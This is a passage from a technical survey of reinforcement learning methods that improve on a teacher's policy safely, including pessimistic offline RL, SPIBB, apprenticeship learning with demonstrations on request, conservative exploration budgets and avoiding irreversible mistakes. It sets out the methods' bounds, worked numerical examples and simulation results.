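Petrik and colleagues proved that finding $\hat\pi$ is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to exist for large systems. Even finding the worst model for one given policy is NP-hard, because the same transition probabilities have to lower that policy's utility and raise the teacher's. The problem becomes easy if the agent knows the exact transition probabilities for the teacher's actions. The teacher's utility is then the same in every model, and the agent only has to maximize its own policy's lowest utility across the models.

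Demonstrations supply most of that knowledge, and the practical algorithm in the paper treats it as complete by setting the model's error to zero at the teacher's actions. The safety proof doesn't cover this shortcut. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) point out that if the teacher has some chance of taking each action in every state, the algorithm sets every error to zero and treats the fitted model as exact.

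### Treating rare pairs as dead ends

An earlier construction needs only one model. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, mainly study agents that don't know the reward, but they also sketch a method for unknown dynamics. Let $Z$ be the set of state-action pairs that the teacher visited often enough. The model uses the observed transition frequencies for pairs in $Z$ and sends every other pair to a "dead state", which the agent can never leave. This extends the ditch default from the shortcut example to pairs with too few records.

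With known, non-negative rewards and a dead state that pays nothing, the simulation lemma gives a short proof that this works. Suppose the model is within variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth at every pair in $Z$, and the teacher leaves $Z$ in at most a fraction $\eta$ of trials. No policy can gain anything in the model by leaving $Z$, so the model overrates every policy by at most $H^2\varepsilon R_{\max}$. It underrates the teacher by at most $H^2\varepsilon R_{\max}+\eta HR_{\max}$. The policy it rates best therefore satisfies

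$$U(\hat\pi)\ge U(\pi_T)-2H^2\varepsilon R_{\max}-\eta HR_{\max}.$$

The agent gets this guarantee from a single fit, whereas the 2005 algorithm has to run overrated policies to expose them.

In the small ten-state system of the earlier sections, a total loss of 1 allows $\varepsilon=0.0025$ and $\eta=0.05$. Petrik and colleagues' limit then requires about 1.1 million records for each pair in $Z$. Collecting them takes roughly 870 million demonstrations and no trials, by Lemma 2 of the 2005 paper. That is about 17,000 times fewer demonstrations than the 2005 formula requires, but much of the reduction comes from looser tolerances and a sharper limit on counted frequencies. Syed and Schapire's own bound is of order $|S|^3|A|/\varepsilon^3$ demonstrations, ignoring logarithms, where $\varepsilon$ now measures the extra loss. Abbeel and Ng's bound has the same powers of these quantities.

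The dead state wastes information because the model treats a state-action pair that is one record short of the threshold as a crash, even if the teacher has used that pair safely a thousand times. The guarantee also still allows a policy to perform slightly worse than the teacher's.

### The worst model that fits the data

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, replace the threshold with a set of plausible models from any class $\mathfrak M$, which may consist of tables, formulas or neural networks. Their method has three steps:

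1. Find the model in $\mathfrak M$ that makes the $n$ recorded transitions most likely.
2. Keep every model whose average log-likelihood is within a margin of order $\ln(|\mathfrak M|/\delta)/n$ of that best fit.
3. Rate each policy by its lowest utility in the remaining models, $\tilde U(\pi)$, and return the policy with the highest such rating.

This way of rating policies is called pessimism. The margin in step 2 is wide enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the real dynamics remain in the set if they were in $\mathfrak M$ to begin with. The lowest utility in the set then can't exceed the real one, so $\tilde U(\pi)\le U(\pi)$ for every policy. For any comparison policy $\pi'$,

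$$U(\pi')-U(\hat\pi)\;\le\;U(\pi')-\tilde U(\hat\pi)\;\le\;U(\pi')-\tilde U(\pi').$$

Pessimism thus removes $\varepsilon_2$, the error from overrating the chosen policy, and leaves only the amount by which the method underrates the comparison policy. The coverage coefficient of $\hat\pi$, which makes a single fit risky in Ross and Bagnell's analysis, no longer appears in the bound.

The resulting theorem limits the loss to the order of

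$$H^2R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{c_{\pi'}\ln(|\mathfrak M|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $H$ stands for $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the discounted setting that Uehara and Sun use. They replace $c_{\pi'}$ with a ratio of squared model errors that is never larger and can be much smaller. With the teacher as the comparison policy and as the source of the data, the coefficient is 1. For a million candidate models, ten steps and a loss of 1, the formula then calls for about 168,000 transitions, before the unspecified constant. For a table, $|S|^2|A|$ takes the place of $\ln|\mathfrak M|$, up to logarithms, and the small system needs about two million transitions, or 200,000 demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell's bound has a similar size for that system, but it grows with the square of $c_{\pi'}$, and half of the data must come from new trials.

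The guarantee holds for all comparison policies at once, so the agent does not need to know in advance which good policy the data cover. But the agent can return a policy slightly worse than the teacher's. For example, if the teacher's policy has an estimated value of 8 ± 0.2 and policy C has one of 8 ± 0.1, the agent compares their lower bounds, 7.8 and 7.9, and switches to C, although the teacher's policy may be worth 8.2.

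### Pessimism about the gain over a reference

*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) rules this out by combining a set of plausible models, like Uehara and Sun's, with Petrik and colleagues' rule of maximizing the worst-case gain. Its method, ARMOR, compares each policy with a reference policy. The agent must be able to look up the reference policy's action in any state, but the data can come from a different policy.

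In one example for ARMOR, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells. The leftmost cell gives a reward of 0.1 and the rightmost gives 1. The data contain only moves to the left, while the reference policy always moves right. A purely pessimistic agent goes left because it has no evidence of any reward on the right. ARMOR goes right because one plausible model has the large reward there, and in that model any policy that goes left does much worse than the reference. ARMOR therefore matches the reference policy without ever learning that the policy is good.

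ARMOR never returns a policy worse than the reference, as long as the margin is wide enough to keep the real dynamics in the set. A second theorem compares ARMOR's policy with any other policy $\pi'$, and has the same form as Uehara and Sun's, with $\sqrt{c_{\pi'}}+\sqrt{c_{\text{ref}}}$ in place of $\sqrt{c_{\pi'}}$. So the agent needs no data about the reference to be sure of doing at least as well, but it needs data about both the reference and $\pi'$ to be sure of an improvement.

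Bhardwaj and colleagues also show that no improvement can be guaranteed when the reference policy is the best policy in some model that fits the data, because no other policy beats it in that model. An agent can certify an improvement on a teacher only if a single policy beats the teacher in every plausible model. This is why running ARMOR again on its own output gives no further improvement.

### Copying the teacher where records are few

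SPIBB, a method by Laroche and colleagues, changes the teacher's policy only where there are plenty of data, which avoids the search for a worst model. If a state-action pair has fewer records than a threshold $N_\wedge$ set by the designer, the new policy must take that action in that state with the same probability as the teacher. In each state, the agent can use the fitted model to redistribute the remaining probability among the actions that meet the threshold.

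Suppose the teacher takes three actions in some state with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third has too few records. The new policy still takes the third action 20% of the time and gives the other 80% to whichever of the first two the model prefers. Because the agent may not take the third action more often than the teacher did, it can't build a plan around a teacher's mistake that happened to turn out well. A variant lets the agent take a rarely recorded action less often than the teacher, but never more often. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes this variant as removing all probability from such an action if it looks worse than the policy's current value.

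For the stricter version, Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the new policy falls short of the teacher by no more than

$$\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}}-\big[\hat U(\hat\pi)-\hat U(\pi_T)\big],$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. The bracket is the gain that the model predicts, so the agent has a strict guarantee if this gain exceeds the first term. The designer chooses $N_\wedge$, so a few rare pairs don't ruin the bound for the whole system, as they do when every pair has to reach the threshold.

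The theorem explains why the method is sensible, but it doesn't certify the policies in the paper's experiments. One test has 25 states, four actions, $\gamma=0.95$ and a largest return of 1. With $N_\wedge=20$ and $\delta=0.05$, the first term of the theorem's bound is 128. Reducing it to 0.1 would take a threshold of 33 million records per state-action pair, though thresholds of 10 or 20 worked well in the experiments.

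### Reweighting the demonstrations

A further family of methods, which includes work by Thomas and colleagues from 2015, needs no dynamics model. These methods reweight the teacher's demonstrations, a technique called importance sampling. To rate a policy $\pi$, the agent multiplies the total reward of each demonstration by

$$\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_T(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

and averages the results. The product is the probability of the recorded trial under $\pi$ divided by its probability under the teacher. The transition probabilities are the same in both and cancel, so the agent never has to estimate them. It accepts $\pi$ only if a lower confidence limit on this average is above the teacher's performance.

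Reweighting demonstrations doesn't rely on a class of models that could be wrong, and the number of states doesn't matter. But the agent must know how likely the teacher was to take each recorded action, and the weights can vary enormously. Suppose the teacher flips a coin between two actions at each of ten steps, and $\pi$ always takes the first. On average, only one demonstration in 1,024 agrees with $\pi$ throughout. That demonstration gets a weight of 1,024, and the others get zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, a 5% error requires 738 demonstrations that follow $\pi$. Collecting that many takes about 756,000 demonstrations on average, or 774 million if trials last twenty steps. Laroche and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Guo and colleagues that the data these methods need grow exponentially with the horizon.

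A fitted table does better because it doesn't need a demonstration that follows $\pi$ from start to finish. In the coin-flip example, half of the records in every state show the right action, and the table can use all of them.

### Many poor records and a few good ones

There are often few good demonstrations but many records of mediocre operation. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) uses both to train an agent that doesn't know the reward. Its method, MILO, fits a dynamics model to the mediocre records and penalizes state-action pairs more heavily where the model's predictions are uncertain. It then looks for a policy that incurs little penalty and whose simulated trials resemble the teacher's recorded states and actions.

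For costs between 0 and 1 per step, the resulting policy's expected cost exceeds the teacher's by at most

$$8H^2\,\mathbb E_{\pi_T}\big[\min(\sigma(s,a),1)\big]+2H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{2n_e}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is an upper bound on the model's error at each state-action pair, $n_e$ is the number of pairs recorded from the teacher, and $\mathcal F$ is the set of cost functions that might be the true one. The first term depends on the plentiful data only through how well they cover the pairs the teacher visits, so the policy that produced them can be bad as long as it visited those pairs too.

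For ten-step trials and 1,000 candidate cost functions, about 8,500 of the teacher's pairs reduce the second term to 0.5 at $\delta=0.05$. Reducing the first term to 0.5 requires the model's error to average 0.000625 along the teacher's trials. In the small system, that takes tens of millions of records for each pair the teacher commonly visits. Chang and colleagues point out that their second term grows with $H$, compared with $H^2$ in a standard bound for plain copying. But for a deterministic teacher with one fixed rule, the sharper analysis of copying required only 100 demonstrations, or 1,000 pairs, in the small system.

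### What happened in simulation

Laroche and colleagues ran the largest comparison. In their 5-by-5 grid, a move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner. The teacher's utility was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. They generated 100,000 datasets, trained a policy on each dataset with each method, and recorded the mean utility over all runs and over the worst 1%.

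Fitting a table and planning in it beat the teacher on average, but its worst runs were far worse than the teacher, sometimes even with large datasets. The teacher took some actions so rarely that even a large dataset had only one or two records of them, and the planner favored those that happened to turn out well. SPIBB's looser variant stayed above the teacher in the worst 1% of runs. The stricter variant, which is the one covered by the theorem, did slightly worse and fell below the teacher when the threshold was low and only ten trials were recorded. A method based on importance sampling was nearly safe but improved little when there was little data.

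Pessimism about total reward did worst. Under its policies, the agent stayed in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, and ignored the goal. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the method includes a final test against the teacher. The policies failed that test every time, so an agent that followed it would have kept the teacher. A related method, which subtracts a penalty for rarely recorded actions, did very well on average when its penalty setting was 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like plain planning, and at 0.004 the agent again ignored the goal. Nobody can tune such a setting reliably without running the policies.

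The results also depended on how good the teacher was. In randomly generated systems with 50 states and a poor teacher, plain planning was safe and performed best on average, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. When the teacher was nearly optimal, only the SPIBB methods were safe, by a standard that allows a limited loss. In a simulated helicopter task with a neural network in place of the table, plain learning made the teacher's policy worse on average, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible score. SPIBB improved the average at every threshold of 1 or more, and the worst 10% at thresholds of 8 or more.

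These figures don't show how often each method fell below the teacher. A poor average over the worst 1% means that failures occurred, but failure rates of 1% and 30% could produce the same average. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* reports that its method improved on SPIBB in both safety and mean performance at a threshold of 10.

Petrik and colleagues tested their approximate algorithm on two problems, a model of customers using a website and energy trading with a battery. With few samples, a policy planned in the fitted model could perform significantly worse than the teacher's. In the website problem, the approximate algorithm was reliably safe and gained the most when the model was poor, because it changed the teacher's actions only where it had good data. In the battery problem, it did best in most cases. The designers knew the battery's physics, so the agent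 had to learn only how prices move between ten levels, instead of the dynamics of 1,000 state-action pairs. The results are averaged over 40 runs for the website and five for the battery, too few to reveal a failure that happens once in a hundred datasets.

ARMOR's test comes closest to counting failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues used 14 datasets of simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks. Their reference policy was copied from an expert and often took actions the data didn't contain. ARMOR was no worse than the reference on all 14 datasets and clearly better on five. Here "no worse" means that the confidence intervals overlapped, which is easy to achieve when results vary widely between runs. Still, a good reference helped a lot on human recordings of hammering, opening a door and moving an object. Without that reference, ARMOR scored 1.9, 6.3 and 0.4 on a scale where a random policy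 scores 0 and an expert about 100. With it, ARMOR made significant progress on all three tasks.

Chang and colleagues gave MILO a million transitions from policies that performed 25% to 66% as well as the teacher, plus very few of the teacher's state-action pairs. MILO came close to the teacher on three of five simulated tasks and beat plain copying on all five. With a full demonstration's worth of pairs, it also matched the teacher on the other two. Removing the penalty generally made MILO worse. Chang and colleagues then replaced the million transitions with records from worse policies, which were likely to cover less of what the teacher does. The table gives MILO's performance as a share of the teacher's.

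| Task | Original records | Records from a policy about half as good | Records from a random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

In the half-cheetah task, performance fell from 96% to 1%, while the same change barely reduced performance in the ant task. MILO always returns a policy, even when coverage is poor. It has only recordings of the teacher's policy, so it has no other policy to return.

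### What the teacher's data cannot certify

How precisely the agent can rate a policy depends on how often the teacher did what the policy does. Let $p^\pi_t(s,a)$ and $p^T_t(s,a)$ be the probabilities that the policy and the teacher visit a pair at step $t$. After $n$ demonstrations, a table with separate entries for each step has about $n\,p^T_t(s,a)$ records of the pair. If $v_t(s,a)$ is the variance of the later value after one transition from there, the errors of the individual entries add up to a variance of about

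$$\frac1n\sum_t\sum_{s,a}\frac{p^\pi_t(s,a)^2}{p^T_t(s,a)}\,v_t(s,a)$$

in the policy's rating. This is the leading term for Yin and Wang's method, which matches Jiang and Li's lower bound. If a policy always takes an action that the teacher takes in one demonstration out of a hundred, that action's term is a hundred times larger than it would be with the policy's own trials.

Suppose the teacher's usual action succeeds 80% of the time, and the rare action, which appears in about 1% of demonstrations, has succeeded in 85% of its records. The agent needs about 600 records of the rare action before the lower confidence limit on its success rate reaches 80% at $\delta=0.05$. Collecting those records takes about 60,000 demonstrations, whereas about 600 demonstrations would be enough to estimate the usual action's success rate to the same precision.

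If the teacher always takes the same action in a given state, the table has no records of any other action there. A policy that differs from the teacher's must take an untried action in some state it reaches, and a crash is one plausible outcome. The agent can therefore certify only the teacher's own policy, no matter how many demonstrations it has. To find an improvement it can certify using a table, the agent needs a teacher who varies its actions, or records from several teachers.

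A formula for the dynamics relaxes this requirement, because the data only have to cover the right directions in feature space. Uehara and Sun, and also Chang and colleagues, measure this coverage with a relative condition number, which is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the policy's mean squared feature value to the data's. If the only feature is a control setting, and its mean square is 0.25 under the policy and 0.01 under the teacher, the number is 25, even if no exact setting ever recurs. But a very consistent teacher can still leave a direction uncovered. If a pilot always moves the stick in exact proportion to the helicopter's tilt, and both are features, regression can't separate their effects. The number is then infinite for any policy that breaks this proportion.

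All the model-based certificates require the real dynamics to be among the plausible models. ARMOR's practical version also uses neural networks to search for the worst model, and Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the search finds a model much less bad than the true worst case.

If the class of models is wrong, more data can make a false certificate look stronger. The model in the helicopter example has a single control coefficient, but the true value is 1.0 in slow flight and 0.4 in fast flight. If the teacher only flies slowly, the set of plausible coefficients shrinks around 1.0 as records accumulate, and the margin of error shrinks for every policy, including the fast ones. The agent may then certify a fast manoeuvre that relies on controls two and a half times as effective as the real ones. The teacher's records don't expose the mistake because they include no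 fast flight.

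## Learning while the teacher is still available

If a teacher has only flown slowly, the records cannot show how the controls behave in fast flight. While the teacher is still available, the agent can ask for another demonstration, run the teacher's policy instead of its own, or ask what to do in a state it doesn't recognize. Each demonstration takes up the teacher's time, each poor trial loses reward, and some mistakes are irreversible. Methods differ in which of these problems they limit, and one that needs very few demonstrations may still allow many crashes.

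### Demonstrations on request

The 2005 algorithm collects all its demonstrations before the agent acts, so it needs enough of them for the worst case. *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2010) has the teacher watch the agent before deciding whether to give a demonstration. The agent runs the policy that is best under its model. If the teacher believes it could have done better than the agent, it gives a demonstration from the same start state, and the agent adds both runs to its data. The bound counts only demonstrations that follow an actual shortfall of more than $\alpha$, so an agent can outperform a mediocre teacher without penalty.

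This solves the problem of the agent that kept choosing a cautious policy worth 8.5 because its model estimated the value of the teacher's manoeuvre at 8 instead of 9.8. Suppose that estimate came from two failures in ten tries. A teacher who sees the agent earn 8.5 demonstrates the manoeuvre again. After four more successes, the estimated failure rate falls to 2 in 14, the estimated value rises to 8.57, and the agent switches to the manoeuvre.

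Walsh and colleagues prove in general that every poor trial leads to useful data. They call the result the Explore-Exploit-Explain lemma. Let $\pi_A$ be the agent's policy, and suppose that it falls short, so $U(\pi_A)<U(\pi_T)-\alpha$. If the model overrates $\pi_A$ by more than $\alpha/2$, the simulation lemma implies that the agent's own trials have a good chance of visiting a badly modelled state-action pair ("explore"). If it doesn't, then

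$$\hat U(\pi_T)\;\le\;\hat U(\pi_A)\;\le\;U(\pi_A)+\frac\alpha2\;<\;U(\pi_T)-\frac\alpha2.$$

The first inequality holds because the agent picked the policy with the highest rating. The model's rating of the teacher is therefore too low by more than $\alpha/2$, and a demonstration has a good chance of visiting a badly modelled pair ("explain"). If $\pi_A$ doesn't fall short, the agent is doing well enough ("exploit"). If the model can be wrong only a limited number of times, the numbers of poor trials and demonstrations are also limited.

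For tables, Walsh and colleagues cite a limit of order $|S|^2|A|/\varepsilon^2$ on the number of visits to pairs that are not yet accurate. In the small system with ten states, two actions, ten steps and $\alpha=1$, we can split the allowed error of $\alpha/2$ evenly between the two terms of the simulation lemma, which gives $\varepsilon=0.0025$ and an average of at least one useful visit in every 40 poor trials. The limit is then about 1.3 billion demonstrations, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with $1.5\times10^{13}$ in the 2005 formula. Most of this reduction comes from tighter analysis and looser tolerances. Waiting helps because the teacher can stop as soon as the agent no longer falls short, which may happen long before the limit.

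### The combination lock

Walsh and colleagues also show that some systems are practically impossible to learn by trial and error but easy to learn with a teacher. Whether a system is one of these depends on what kind of learner can predict it.

A mistake-bounded learner has to answer every question. When it is wrong, it sees the right answer, and its total number of mistakes must stay below a polynomial limit, whatever the order of the questions. A "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learner may answer "don't know", as Strehl and Littman's regression does. Every other answer must be accurate to within $\varepsilon$, and the number of "don't know" answers must stay below a polynomial limit. For deterministic systems, any KWIK learner becomes mistake-bounded if it guesses instead of saying "don't know", but not every mistake-bounded learner can be turned into a KWIK learner.

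Suppose a lock has 20 tumblers, each with two positions. Some tumblers may not matter, and the lock opens when all the others are in the right position. A failed attempt doesn't show which tumblers were wrong. If all 20 matter, only one of the 1,048,576 settings works, so an agent that tries them one by one needs about 524,000 attempts on average. Each extra tumbler that matters doubles this number. A KWIK learner has to output "don't know" for nearly every untried setting, because any of them might open the lock.

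A mistake-bounded learner can predict that the lock stays closed until it sees the lock open. It then lists the positions of all 20 tumblers and predicts that the lock opens only if every position matches the list. If the lock later opens with a tumbler in a different position, the learner removes that tumbler from the list because it doesn't matter. On its own, an agent with this learner would never open the lock, because its model predicts that every attempt fails. One demonstration gives it a combination that works. It needs another only if something prevents it from using that combination, such as a tumbler stuck in a different position at the start of a trial, and the teacher still opens the lock. Each further demonstration removes at least one tumbler from the list, and at most 19 can be irrelevant if at least one matters. So 20 demonstrations are always enough, or $n$ for $n$ tumblers.

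Langford's chain of correct choices looked similar to the lock, but on the chain E3 could match the teacher's exponential advantage over random search. The chain has only one state per choice, and an agent can see how far along it is. The lock has more than a million settings and gives no sign of progress, so a method that is polynomial in the number of states doesn't help. The teacher's advantage depends on the agent knowing the form of the rule. If the settings that open the lock could be any set at all, a demonstration would reveal only one of them.

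The main theorem covers every system whose dynamics and rewards a learner can predict with a limited number of mistakes, including systems with random outcomes. In one such class, each action has preconditions and a random effect, and the agent gets a clear signal when the preconditions fail. If the agent knows the possible effects in advance, it needs at most $|A|n$ demonstrations to learn the preconditions, where $n$ is the number of conditions that could matter. It learns the probabilities of the effects partly from its own trials.

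The learner's pessimistic default usually makes the agent's trials safer. But in the proof for this class, an agent that finds no way to reach the goal requests a demonstration by acting at random until the trial ends, or by ending the trial if it can, as it would have to on a helicopter.

### Traces for a taxi and a robot

In a simulated taxi task on a 5-by-5 grid, Walsh and colleagues' agent learned to behave optimally with 4 to 7 demonstrations per run, sooner than the best method of the time that had no teacher. In a second test, the agent had to stack three blocks with unreliable actions, and two extra actions did nothing 80% of the time. It needed only one demonstration from an optimal teacher to learn the preconditions and avoid the extra actions. When the teacher used the extra actions half the time, the agent took longer but eventually performed optimally, better than its teacher.

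Another test used a Lego robot, which a person drove by remote control to give the demonstrations. When the agent already knew how the walls affected its movement, it needed 5 demonstrations and 159 learning steps. When it had to learn this too, the number of conditions rose from 6 to 60, but the number of demonstrations only doubled to 10, and the learning steps rose to 516.

In *Efficient Apprenticeship Learning with Smart Humans*, Subramanian and Littman (2010) report that a robot learned to fetch and deliver a Rubik's Cube from a single demonstration. Their model predicts "no change" for any condition it hasn't seen. They counted the task as learned once the robot had completed it twice on its own from random start states. Two successes show that the robot can do the task, but they are weak evidence of reliability, since a robot that fails three times in ten would succeed twice in a row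 about half the time.

### Telling the teacher what to expect

In this protocol the teacher has to judge every trial, and some of its demonstrations teach the agent nothing. In the shortcut example with the hopeful default, the agent tries 20 shortcuts and ends in a ditch each time. After each failure the teacher drives the road again, although the agent's model of the road was already exact.

Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison (2011) had the agent tell the teacher the utility it expected. By the inequalities above, if the agent announces at least $U(\pi_T)-\alpha/2$ but then falls more than $\alpha$ short of the teacher's utility, its model must have overestimated the utility of the agent's policy by more than $\alpha/2$. The agent's own trials can correct that error without a demonstration. If the agent announces less than that, the model must underestimate the utility of the teacher's policy,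 and a demonstration is needed only in this case.

The teacher can decide this before the trial and only has to know its own utility. In the shortcut example, the agent announces a value of 1 and the road earns 0.8. The teacher avoids giving 20 demonstrations, but the agent still ends up in a ditch 20 times.

### Paying for risky trials with safe ones

To limit the loss of reward, the designer can set a floor. After every trial, the agent's expected total so far must be at least a fixed fraction of what the teacher's policy would have earned,

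$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}U(\pi_i)\;\ge\;(1-\lambda)\,t\,U(\pi_T)\qquad\text{for every }t,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the policy in trial $i$ and $\lambda$ is the share of reward that the agent may lose. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, studied this rule for repeated choices without states. Their example is a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time.

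The difference between the two sides is a budget. Suppose the teacher earns 10 per trial and $\lambda=0.1$, so the floor rises by 9 per trial. Each run of the teacher's policy adds 1 to the budget. Trying a policy that might earn nothing could reduce the budget by 9, so the agent has to run the teacher's policy nine times before each such trial.

The agent doesn't know the true utility of a new policy, so it records each trial in a table using the lower confidence limit of the policy's utility. When more data raise that limit, the agent corrects the entries for earlier trials. The table starts with 90 runs of the teacher's policy.

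| Step | Value entered per trial | Change in budget | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 runs of the teacher's policy | 10 | +90 | 90 |
| 10 trials of a new policy | 0 | −90 | 0 |
| Lower limit for the new policy rises to 6 | 6 | +60 | 60 |
| 20 more trials of the new policy | 6 | −60 | 0 |

If the limit rises above 9, further trials of the new policy add to the budget, so the agent no longer needs the teacher to supply it.

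The algorithm of Wu and colleagues, Conservative UCB, always considers the option with the highest upper confidence limit, because that option might be the best. It runs this option if the budget would stay non-negative, and the teacher's otherwise. With $K$ alternatives to the teacher, its regret after $n$ trials, compared with always choosing the best option, is of order

$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\lambda\mu_0}.$$

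Here $\mu_0$ is the teacher's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and $L$ grows only logarithmically with $n$. The first term is the usual regret from learning, and the second is the regret added by the floor. Halving $\lambda$ doubles the added regret. The added regret grows with the number of trials only through $L$, so it eventually becomes negligible per trial.

The company could instead save up the whole budget before it starts to explore. That multiplies the usual regret by a factor of order $1/(\lambda\mu_0)$, which is 20 for $\lambda=0.1$ and $\mu_0=0.5$. Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $K/(\lambda\mu_0)$, so no algorithm can avoid the added regret altogether. The bound holds even if the agent has to be above the floor only at the end.

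### The same floor when actions change the state

In a system with states, an action that looks safe can lead to a state from which even the teacher's policy earns little. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extended the budget to this case. The extension is simple when trials have a fixed length, because every trial starts afresh. The agent fits a table and uses it to compute a lower limit on each policy's utility. Records from running the teacher's policy also improve the table, which helps the agent rate other policies.

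The number of trials that go to the teacher's policy is then at most of order

$$\frac{H^5|S|^2|A|\ln(n/\delta)}{\lambda r(\Delta+\lambda r)},$$

where $n$ is the total number of steps, $\Delta$ is the amount by which the teacher falls short of the best policy and $r$ is a positive lower limit on the reward at every state-action pair. In the small system with $\lambda=0.1$, $r=0.5$ and $\Delta=1$, this is about 380 million times the logarithm. The number grows slowly with the length of the project, but it starts very high. It is also infinite if $r=0$, so it doesn't cover a system in which a crashed helicopter earns nothing.

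If the system runs continuously without resets, returning to the teacher's policy may not immediately rebuild the budget, because the agent may first have to recover from a bad state. Garcelon and colleagues therefore assume that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible damage. Even under this assumption, the agent may follow the teacher's policy for on the order of $\sqrt n$ steps.

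They tested the method on a simulated warehouse with room for six items and random demand. The teacher's rule earned an average of 0.565 per step, while the best possible policy earned 0.603. In 100 runs of 70,000 steps each, the conservative agent never fell below the floor. A standard exploring agent learned faster but was below the floor for a significant part of the first 15,000 steps, especially when $\lambda$ was small.

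### Why a floor on the total allows a crash

In the numerical example, an agent that has run the teacher's policy 1,000 times has a budget of 1,000, which is enough for 111 trials that earn nothing. A website would have those 111 bad trials among many good ones, but an engineer with only one helicopter would lose it in the first bad trial.

The loss would not even show up in the budget at once. If the helicopter is destroyed on the next trial and the agent never earns anything again, the agent still satisfies the condition for 111 trials, counting the crash, because the floor takes that long to catch up with the 10,000 it has already earned. The calculation assumes that every trial starts fresh, so it counts a crash as the loss of only one trial's reward.

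*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) studies a stricter rule, under which good results in earlier trials can't make up for a worse policy later. In every trial, the policy's expected reward must be at most a fixed amount $\kappa$ below the teacher's. This excludes policies that do badly on average but still allows occasional bad failures. With $\kappa=1$ and a teacher that earns 10, the rule allows a policy that matches the teacher except in one trial in ten, when it crashes at the start and earns nothing.

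Meeting the stricter rule adds at least as much regret as meeting the floor on the total. According to a lower bound that the paper cites from Yang and colleagues (2022), even that floor adds regret of order $H^3|S||A|\Delta/(\kappa(\kappa+\Delta))$ for any agent. For the small system with $\Delta=1$, this is 10,000 when $\kappa=1$ and about 182,000 when $\kappa=0.1$, leaving out the constant.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) deals with irreversible mistakes by replacing the sum of rewards with a product. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far, so the product is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run.

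Research in this field usually aims for the average regret per step to go to zero. If each step carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the average regret against a teacher who is always safe is only 0.01, but the chance of surviving 10,000 steps is $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or about $2\times10^{-44}$. To keep the total risk over those steps near 1%, the risk per step has to be about one in a million. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero as the run gets longer.

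### Keeping a way back

An agent can avoid some irreversible mistakes by itself if it can recognize them in advance. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel propose that an exploring agent should only enter states it can get back from. They also consider requiring a minimum expected reward, or keeping the agent within a set of safe states that an expert specifies. For a helicopter, experienced pilots could list the positions, speeds and angles from which it would still land safely if the controls were switched off.

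Their test is a grid in which every cell has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can't climb more than one level at a time, so some pits have no way out. It sees the heights of the neighbouring cells before it moves. The safe explorer enters a cell only if the known part of the map contains a guaranteed way back. It doesn't have to be able to turn round immediately, and an unsafe move may become safe once the agent has seen more of the map.

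In the maps that Moldovan and Abbeel show, an explorer based on R-max jumped into pits and got trapped, while the safe explorer uncovered the whole area it could reach and return from. Safe exploration is NP-hard when the transition probabilities are uncertain, so they use an approximation that takes about as much computation as ordinary planning. They expect it to work for grids of 10,000 cells or more.

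The agent can do this without a teacher because it sees a cliff before it jumps. In the driving example, the agent can't see beforehand whether it could get back from a shortcut, so if it had to be sure of getting back, it would never take one.

### Handing control back in unfamiliar states

If the teacher is a control program that can take over at any time, the agent can rely on it in unfamiliar states. The method in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* first copies the teacher by storing pairs of a state and the action the teacher took there. A new state counts as known if it is within a threshold distance $\theta$ of a stored state. In a known state, the agent takes the nearest stored state's action, plus a little random noise. In an unknown state, the teacher's policy takes over until the system returns to a known state.

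Suppose only tilt matters, the stored states have tilts of 0, 2 and 4 degrees, and $\theta$ is 1.5. The agent flies by itself at 5 degrees. If the noise or a gust pushes the tilt to 6 degrees, the teacher takes over. When a noisy action turns out better than the stored one, the agent can improve its policy. Over time, it also adjusts which states count as known.

The method was designed for tasks like parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and running a business, and was tested on all four. Failure while learning these tasks means a crash, a fallen pole or a bankruptcy. Without noise, the agent acts as safely as the teacher's policy but learns nothing new. More noise helps it find better ways to do the task, but also takes it outside the known region more often and makes damage more likely.

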